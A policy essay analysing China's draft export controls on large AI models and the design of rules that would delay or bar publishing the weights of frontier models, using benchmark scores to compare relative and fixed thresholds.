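Compute counts err the other way, by making mixture-of-experts models such as K3 look weaker than they are. Suppose, as an invented figure, that Moonshot trained K3 on 32 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token, that takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and K3 would need roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better guide to the Chinese frontier, because companies short of chips favour mixture-of-experts designs, which compute counts underrate. That seems right for comparing these Chinese models with one another, since idle experts still store things the model has learned, but total parameters are a poor way to compare them with models of a different design. A parameter count also doesn't reflect how much training a model has had, so a model with two trillion parameters would meet the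 test after one day of training, when it could do almost nothing.

Developers also choose how many parameters a model has, so a company could stay below the threshold by building one with 1.9 trillion, perhaps with little loss in performance. For now, though, companies are planning larger models. Alibaba said in September that it would develop models with between five and ten trillion parameters.

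Because the parameter threshold is fixed, it also keeps old models in the restricted class. China Review News reported in December 2025 that ERNIE 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, and it will still have that many when it is no longer considered advanced. China's Commerce Ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but someone has to decide when a model is outdated.

### Who is in the world's top ten

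The note to the third test refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations, Chinese and foreign, and by large industrial platforms, but does not name a ranking body. It gives an open-ended list of measures that includes overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume (how much people use the model), safety and training efficiency. ChinaTalk reads it as covering any model in the top ten on any one of these measures, however narrow. On that reading, the five listed measures could cover up to 50 models under a single ranking body, and more if a second body ranks the models differently.

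Ranking models by use gives a very different list from ranking them by ability. OpenRouter publishes weekly totals of its customers' use of each model. In the week of 5 to 11 October, the five most-used models were all Chinese, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 41 trillion tokens, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash came third. Yet in the November ranking from SuperCLUE, which tests models on programming, reasoning and other tasks, the same Xiaomi model scored 36.40, about half the score of the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 73.62 (HK01, 2026). People choose "flash" models because they are cheap and fast. A test meant to identify world-leading capability would therefore cover a modest model because it was popular. An exporter could object that OpenRouter is only part of the market, as Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence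 has warned, but the draft sets no minimum size for a platform.

Officials would need further rules to apply even a ranking of ability. SuperCLUE treats scores within one point of each other as a tie, so more than ten models can share the first ten places. It tested only 19 models in November, so a place in its top ten means little more than being in the better half. Its leading Chinese models also change quickly. HK01's earlier report described DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and ByteDance's Doubao as competing for about fifth place in the world around June. By November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash held the top Chinese places.

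Akin reports that a model needs a licence only if it is in the top ten "at the time of export". A developer can therefore start or stop needing a licence because of what its competitors do. According to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, in one week in May the models that had ranked seventh and eighth on OpenRouter dropped off the list, while DeepSeek V4-Pro entered in ninth place after its use doubled. A company that applied for a licence one week might no longer need it when an official opened the file the next. If a foreign customer had a contract for regular updates, some deliveries could need a licence and others might not.

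The timing also leaves a gap for new models, because testers can't publicly rank a model before its release. Moonshot allowed itself up to 11 days between launching K3 and publishing the weights, which gave ranking bodies some time to test it. If Moonshot had published the weights on the first day, K3 would not have been on any public list at the time of export. Its size would still have brought it under the control, but a new DeepSeek model with fewer than two trillion parameters could fall outside it on a literal reading. Officials could close the gap by ranking unreleased models on the developer's own test results, though the note refers to public evaluations.

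Staying unranked for longer would be difficult. Anyone with access to a model can test it without the developer's agreement, and platforms count its use automatically. A company could keep its model off foreign platforms or make access expensive, but it would lose the customers it hoped to win abroad and might find it harder to raise money. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's listing guideline for large-model companies, applicants without much revenue are expected to show that they lead their industry. The evidence listed includes the size of their models and their recent places in mainstream Chinese and foreign rankings. Under the draft rules, the same facts would oblige a company to seek an export licence.

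### When publishing weights is an export

China's Commerce Ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it appeared. In its answers, which IT Home published in full, the ministry said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Handing over a model's weights meets that test, but selling access to the model doesn't. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that keeping the intellectual property when handing over the weights makes no difference.

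| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the control |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | An export that normally needs a full licence |
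| Publishes the weights for everyone | An export with an automatic licence |

Publishing weights online would count as an export, because the ministry lists open-sourcing among the "technology exports" that qualify for automatic licensing. The ministry says this procedure lets companies export the technology more or less as soon as they file. Once the weights are public, they fall under the exclusion for published technology and are no longer controlled.

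The Chinese draft requires a filing before publication, which the American published exclusion does not. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it is less strict about publishing weights than about transferring them privately to one foreign company. A Chinese developer that was refused a licence to send weights to a cloud provider in Singapore could apparently publish them and let the provider download a copy. The drafters may have accepted this because they wanted to encourage open releases, which the ministry gives as one of its two main aims.

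It is uncertain how automatic the licence will be. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that the procedure's practical meaning was unclear, and that compliance duties could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The prohibited list includes AI-driven tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If officials decided that a general-purpose model contained such a tool, its developer could not get an automatic licence.

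### Registration since October

A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue applies, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports they had already begun. They must judge for themselves whether a planned export is on the list. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the registration requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better data before settling the final rules. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

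A week later a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval. MiniMax itself said only that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported, citing Reuters. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the announcement named no model versions, destinations or documents. The episode shows that at least one developer treats an open release as something to register, but not how officials would handle an application they disliked.

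On 20 November, five days after the consultation closed, Akin said that the range of controlled technologies and the list of activities companies must register were still unsettled. The registration duty remained in force while the ministries worked on the final catalogue.

### Why Beijing wants the power

China's Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. It wants to stop criminals and other hostile groups from using AI against important systems, and to keep AI under human control. These aims explain the ban on malicious-code tools well but the top-ten test poorly, because a model can enter the top ten by being popular or cheap to train.

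Other readings emphasize competition. ChinaTalk groups the large-model entry with the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, and notes that Xi Jinping has called such protection a matter of national security. It links the registration of foreign takeovers to Manus, a startup of Chinese origin that Meta bought before Beijing forced the companies to undo the sale. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft responds to Western governments' own demands for control over key technologies. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors sees the draft as a signal that steadier relations with the West will not keep Beijing from acting.

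Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing isn't shutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. The draft's design supports her. It defines a wide class of models and then exempts most of their exports, so officials could tighten the control by withdrawing an exception without writing a new definition. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be worth little if everyone could count on the same treatment. According to the state-linked account, by contrast, the catalogue is meant to define boundaries, and the ministry explained at greater length what it would not control than what it would. Lawyers quoted in that account said the published text reflects several of the companies' requests (UDN). Both readings can be correct, since a government may hold a power in reserve and still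 draft it with its own industry's interests in mind.

Developers have changed what they release. Tencent removed cyberattack functions from its Hy4 model before launching it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). These changes would make it harder for officials to place either model on the prohibited list. But the draft can't be the whole explanation, because Z.AI took precautions in August, before the October draft. It reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. Alibaba went further and kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen private. Ding and Anderson do not give its reason, which may have been commercial. Under the draft, a company that keeps its weights private can sell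 foreigners access through an API without applying for a licence.

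## What happens when the best model is barred and the next-best takes its place

China's top-ten test and the American framework's phrase "state of the art" both identify models by comparing them with others. Any such rule is open to an objection. If a law forbids publishing the weights of the most capable model, the second-best becomes the most capable model that anyone may publish, so the law applies to it too. The same then happens to the third-best, and so on until no model is left. On this argument, a limit that lawmakers described as narrow would forbid every open release.

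### Which models stay in the ranking

The objection is correct if officials rank only released models. Some released model is always the best, or tied for best, so developers could obey a rule against releasing the best model only by releasing nothing. In practice the regress would stop earlier, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In August 2026 Kimi K3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A rule that took effect then would have let developers publish any model weaker than K3, but none stronger, for as long as it lasted.

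The regress disappears if a barred model keeps its place in the ranking. GPT-6 Astra would have been the best model of September 2026 whether or not OpenAI could publish its weights, so barring it would not have moved the second-best model into first place. Lawmakers need only say that the ranking includes every existing model, even those whose developers sell access through an app or keep them private. A developer could then publish a barred model once somebody had built a better one, so the rule would delay open releases without forbidding them permanently.

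A rule that bars the best model is easy to draft, but to apply it officials would have to know about models that the public can't use. For example, Epoch's table of 1 September 2026 has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected partners. A developer that wanted to publish its best model could claim to have a stronger unreleased one, and officials could check the claim only if they had the power to test unreleased models.

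### How long the delay lasts

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. If a law had barred only the release of the top model's weights, Anthropic could have published Fable 5.1's immediately, giving the public a model two points below the best. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. Its more recent estimate, 14 points a year since September 2024, adds three or four days.

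The dates on which new models took the lead give a similar result. In Epoch's table, a new model set the top score 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, on average every 53 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 16 days and OpenAI's o1 for 104. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would have stayed barred for about nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these models as the top two on the index.

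Seven to nine weeks is a short head start, so a legislature might bar anyone from publishing a model's weights until the best existing model is at least five or ten points ahead. For a model that starts at the top, the delay in years is the required gap divided by the yearly growth of the best score. The table includes Epoch's estimate of 6 points a year for older models that did not reason at length before answering.

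| Required gap | Growth of 6 points a year | Growth of 14 points a year | Growth of 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 months | 7.5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 5 points | 10 months | 4.3 months | 4 months |
| 10 points | 20 months | 8.6 months | 8 months |

A gap measured in points gives defenders less time when progress speeds up, which is when they are likely to need more. The five-point gap would have lasted ten months at the old pace and lasts about four at the new one. A legislature could avoid this by setting the delay in months, for example allowing publication eight months after the first model of equal ability appeared. Officials would still have to decide whether two models are equally capable.

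### Four open releases under a required gap

Epoch's scores can be used to apply such a rule to models already published. They date from September 2026, and an official deciding when a model was published would have had fewer test results.

| Open-weight model | Release date | Score | Best score then | Gap | Five-point rule | Ten-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | 142.67 (o1) | 2.95 | Wait until 16 April 2025 | Wait until 7 August 2025 |
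| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.69 | 147.51 (o3-pro) | 6.82 | Publish at once | Wait until 18 November 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.02 | 162.48 (Fable 5) | 10.46 | Publish at once | Publish at once |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | 162.48 (Fable 5) | 5.15 | Publish at once | Still waiting in September 2026 |

The five-point rule would have stopped only DeepSeek-R1, because the other three developers were already further behind than it required. The ten-point rule would have delayed three of the four releases, two of them by three to seven months. The third, K3, would still have been barred when Astra reached 166.

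Some of these results depend on tiny differences in score. Under the five-point rule, DeepSeek could not have published R1 until a rival scored 144.72. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 0.09 short of that on 31 March 2025, with 144.63, so DeepSeek would have waited another 16 days for OpenAI's o3. K3 cleared the five-point rule by 0.15, but Epoch's 90 per cent confidence intervals are about five points wide for K3 and about six for Fable 5.

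Whether GLM-5.2 could have been published would have depended on whether officials counted withheld models. Zhipu released it while the Commerce Department's order was keeping Fable 5 off the market. If officials had counted Fable 5, GLM-5.2 would have trailed the leader by 10.46 points, and Zhipu could have published it. If they had counted only models publicly available that day, the leader would have been GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.71, and the gap of 9.69 points would have required Zhipu to wait., on that count, withdrawing Fable 5 would have made the rule stricter for everyone else, a small example of the regress.

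The organisation that keeps the ranking can also change the gap between models by revising its index. Artificial Analysis, which publishes another combined index, issued three versions in about a week in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in the first and by 57 to 55 in the second, and the two tied at 53 in the third. A five-point rule based on this index would have allowed OpenAI to publish Astra's weights under the first version and forbidden it four days later, though neither model had changed. A law that relies on an outside index would have to name the version.

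### A fixed danger line

An absolute rule also avoids the regress, because it doesn't rank models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, proposed such a rule in a March 2024 comment to NTIA. A developer should release weights only if it can be confident that the release will not cause significant harm (MIRI, 2024). To test for misuse, a skilled evaluator would try to get the model's help with a dangerous task, using every feasible improvement that later users might add. If the model gave meaningful help, its weights would stay private, however many better models existed.

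OpenAI's November 2026 releases show how differently the two kinds of rule can treat the same model. Eleven weeks after designating Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both meet the Critical threshold. Yet Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as an efficient model for everyday work.

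Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57, about the same as September's Astra, at roughly 15 per cent of the cost per task. At least four models ranked above it: Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI could therefore have published Sol's weights on the day of release under a law that barred publishing only the three best models. A law against publishing models at the Critical level would have prohibited this, and would continue to do so however many better models appeared.

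The choice between these rules also determines whether officials should raise or lower a compute threshold. MIRI wanted the threshold to fall as training became more efficient, and thought the regulator should be able to change it quickly based on forecasts. A rule meant to cover only the leading models needs a threshold that rises. An agency told only to keep its threshold up to date would not know which way to move it.

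A fixed threshold covers more of the market every year. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some models will eventually become too capable to be safe at any level of openness, leaving most of the world without access to them. They treat this as a natural consequence of sound risk policy, and possibly the safest course. Losing access would do more harm than it seems if these models include cheap ones like Sol, which businesses would use for ordinary work.

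Lawmakers could allow the threshold for barring release to rise as defences improve. If most organisations had fixed the kinds of flaw that a Critical model can exploit, publishing such a model would do less harm. That is a better reason to relax the rule than a competitor's launch, which makes nobody safer. Lawmakers would need evidence about the defences of hospitals, banks and water companies, as well as about models.

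A fixed threshold is harder to defend when someone has already published an equally dangerous model, because the ban would then prevent little additional harm. Exempting models no more dangerous than those already available would fix this, but the rule would again depend on comparing models, this time on the specific danger it is meant to prevent.

### How good a substitute the next-best model is

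If officials bar the release of the best model's weights, people who want open weights will use the next-best model. Most of them lose little when the gap in capability between the two is small, just as many of Anthropic's customers could turn to other models while Fable 5 was suspended. But attackers can also switch to the next-best model, so a relative rule with a narrow gap gives little protection against them. Widening the gap makes the rule more effective, but honest users lose more.

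Barring the best model might achieve more than its lead in general scores suggests if a dangerous ability appears suddenly as models improve. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were four points apart on Epoch's index but more than 20 points apart on the hacking test ExploitBench. A model that completes a whole attack is much more useful to a criminal than one that nearly does.

The next-best model may also belong to a developer whom the law doesn't reach. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its new closed model, Claude Opus 4, carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Six days after its release, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions. Özcan and colleagues cite combined benchmarks on which R1 did better than Opus 4. Epoch scored R1 slightly lower, at 141.97 against 143.02, with overlapping confidence intervals. Anthropic's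 caution therefore did not keep a model of similar general ability out of circulation. Neither comparison measures help with weapons, so they don't establish that R1 was as dangerous.

A foreign release limits how much a national ban can achieve. If American law had barred an American company from publishing a model as capable as Fable 5 in July 2026, anyone could still have downloaded K3 later that month. The ban would have denied attackers only the difference between the two models, about five points on the index or four months of progress. That could be worthwhile, especially if the difference in hacking ability is larger, but it is much less than the difference between Fable 5 and no model.

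### gpt-oss and dependence on a few companies

OpenAI has voluntarily followed something like a relative rule. On 5 August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years, and two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks writes that OpenAI approved the open release partly because gpt-oss was behind the closed frontier, including GPT-5. If so, OpenAI counted GPT-5 as part of the frontier before the public could use it, which is how a relative rule avoids the regress.

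OpenAI's safeguards combined a comparison, in which the model ranked behind others, with an absolute test. OpenAI had said it would test the model under its Preparedness Framework, and it postponed the release over safety concerns, according to Özcan and colleagues.

The larger version of gpt-oss scored 140.69 on Epoch's index, more than nine points below GPT-5 and slightly below GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. At 15 points a year, that gap is a little over seven months of progress. Alibaba had published a stronger open-weight model, a version of Qwen3 that scored 144.77, 11 days before gpt-oss came out. OpenAI's release therefore gave attackers no more general ability than they could already get by downloading Qwen3, which made it a fairly easy case.

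Brooks objects to the policy behind the decision. He sees OpenAI and Meta converging on a rule that nobody has debated, under which companies publish models behind the frontier and charge for access to frontier models. Meta long championed open releases, but it postponed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might keep future models closed. Brooks expects the result to be "digital feudalism", in which everyone who needs a capable model must rent it from a handful of companies and can't inspect or freely adapt it.

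Brooks would permit open releases by default, even at the frontier, and restrict them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Developers could be required to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and explain their decision in writing. He accepts that a sufficiently dangerous model should stay private, but he rejects a permanent gap between open and closed models and puts the burden of proof on the government.

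In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. By November 2026 OpenAI had designated three of its models as Critical for cybersecurity, so a policymaker could no longer rely on that claim for hacking. But his worry about concentration doesn't depend on the claim, and it matters more who controls the best models as they become more useful.

Closed developers evidently still compete with one another on price, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, 20 per cent below its predecessor's. But according to Artificial Analysis, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no rival beat on both score and cost per task. If any of the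 three changes its terms, its customers can't take the model and run it elsewhere.

Access can depend on approval as well as price. Anthropic decides which security teams and biomedical researchers may use the less restricted Mythos 5.2. This may be a sensible precaution, but applicants it rejects have no equivalent model to download.

A ban on publishing the best weights would not have created this situation, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed anyway. The ban would matter most to a challenger that had caught up with them and wanted to win customers by giving its weights away. Such challengers are rare. Brooks admits that frontier models may cost so much that only companies with other large sources of income can afford to publish them. Most of the adaptation he praises uses weaker models. He counts 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's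 Qwen, and a relative rule would have allowed nearly all of that work.

### How developers would respond

A company can get around a rule against publishing the weights of only the single best model by building a slightly better one and keeping it closed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026. Without the Pro model, GPT-5.5 would have been the new leader on Epoch's scores, with 158.67 against the previous leader's 158.55. Because GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, OpenAI could have published GPT-5.5's weights immediately under such a rule. A rule requiring published models to trail the best model by at least five points would have prevented this, since the two models were only about three points apart.

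A relative rule would also make open developers dependent on their closed rivals. Each time a closed company improved its best model, the limit on open releases would rise. If the closed companies paused, the limit would stay where it was, even if no one had found any danger in the models above it. A rule meant for safety would then give open developers a reason to want their rivals to move faster.

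The rule also doesn't reward a developer for making a model safer. Filtering biological weapons material out of the training data would barely change a model's general score, so the developer would have to wait just as long to release it as a competitor that filtered nothing. If the rule instead set a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, the filtered model might pass the tests and be released immediately. Developers would try to stay just below that limit too, but if the tests are good, this means building models that can't do the dangerous tasks.

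The incentive is worse when the line is based on something other than danger. Brooks describes a "regulatory cliff" in laws that exempt models below a certain cost or amount of compute. Above the line, an open developer faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with its model and has no clear way to comply. A cautious company might stop training just short of the threshold, or finish the model and keep it closed. A law could reduce this problem by specifying tests that models above the line must pass, instead of exposing their developers to open-ended legal risk.

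### What defenders can do with the time

Supporters of a delay can accept that it is temporary and argue that defenders need only a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software before a public release of the model. The *Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, though the count alone can't prove it.

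These figures also suggest that seven weeks is too short. A seven-week delay from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April would have ended in late May or June, before many of the disclosures. After disclosure, a software company still has to write the fix and its customers have to install it, while attackers can read the same announcement and look for customers who haven't.

A large software company in Glasswing could search its own code with the withheld model, but a small hospital outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers. A law that delays a model's release should therefore require developers to give defenders access, and let defenders appeal if a developer refuses.

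Defenders also need to know how long they have. In its 2024 comment, MIRI noted that the open model Mixtral had matched GPT-3.5 after nearly two years. From this it made what it called a naive estimate that weights comparable to the closed models of March 2024 might be available by early 2026. By Epoch's scores, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with the best of those closed models by July 2024, so anyone who had planned for two years would have had only four months. A fixed legal delay would be more predictable, but only for developers who obey it. A foreign release or a theft of the weights would end the head start without warning.

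The time needed depends on the danger. Four months could be enough to repair a widely used web browser, and eight might let a careful bank replace its most exposed systems. But some defences, such as a vaccine against a new virus, take years, and the delay from even a ten-point gap would end long before they were ready. Lawmakers who want to keep abilities that require such defences out of circulation would need a fixed threshold and agreement from the other countries whose developers could cross it.
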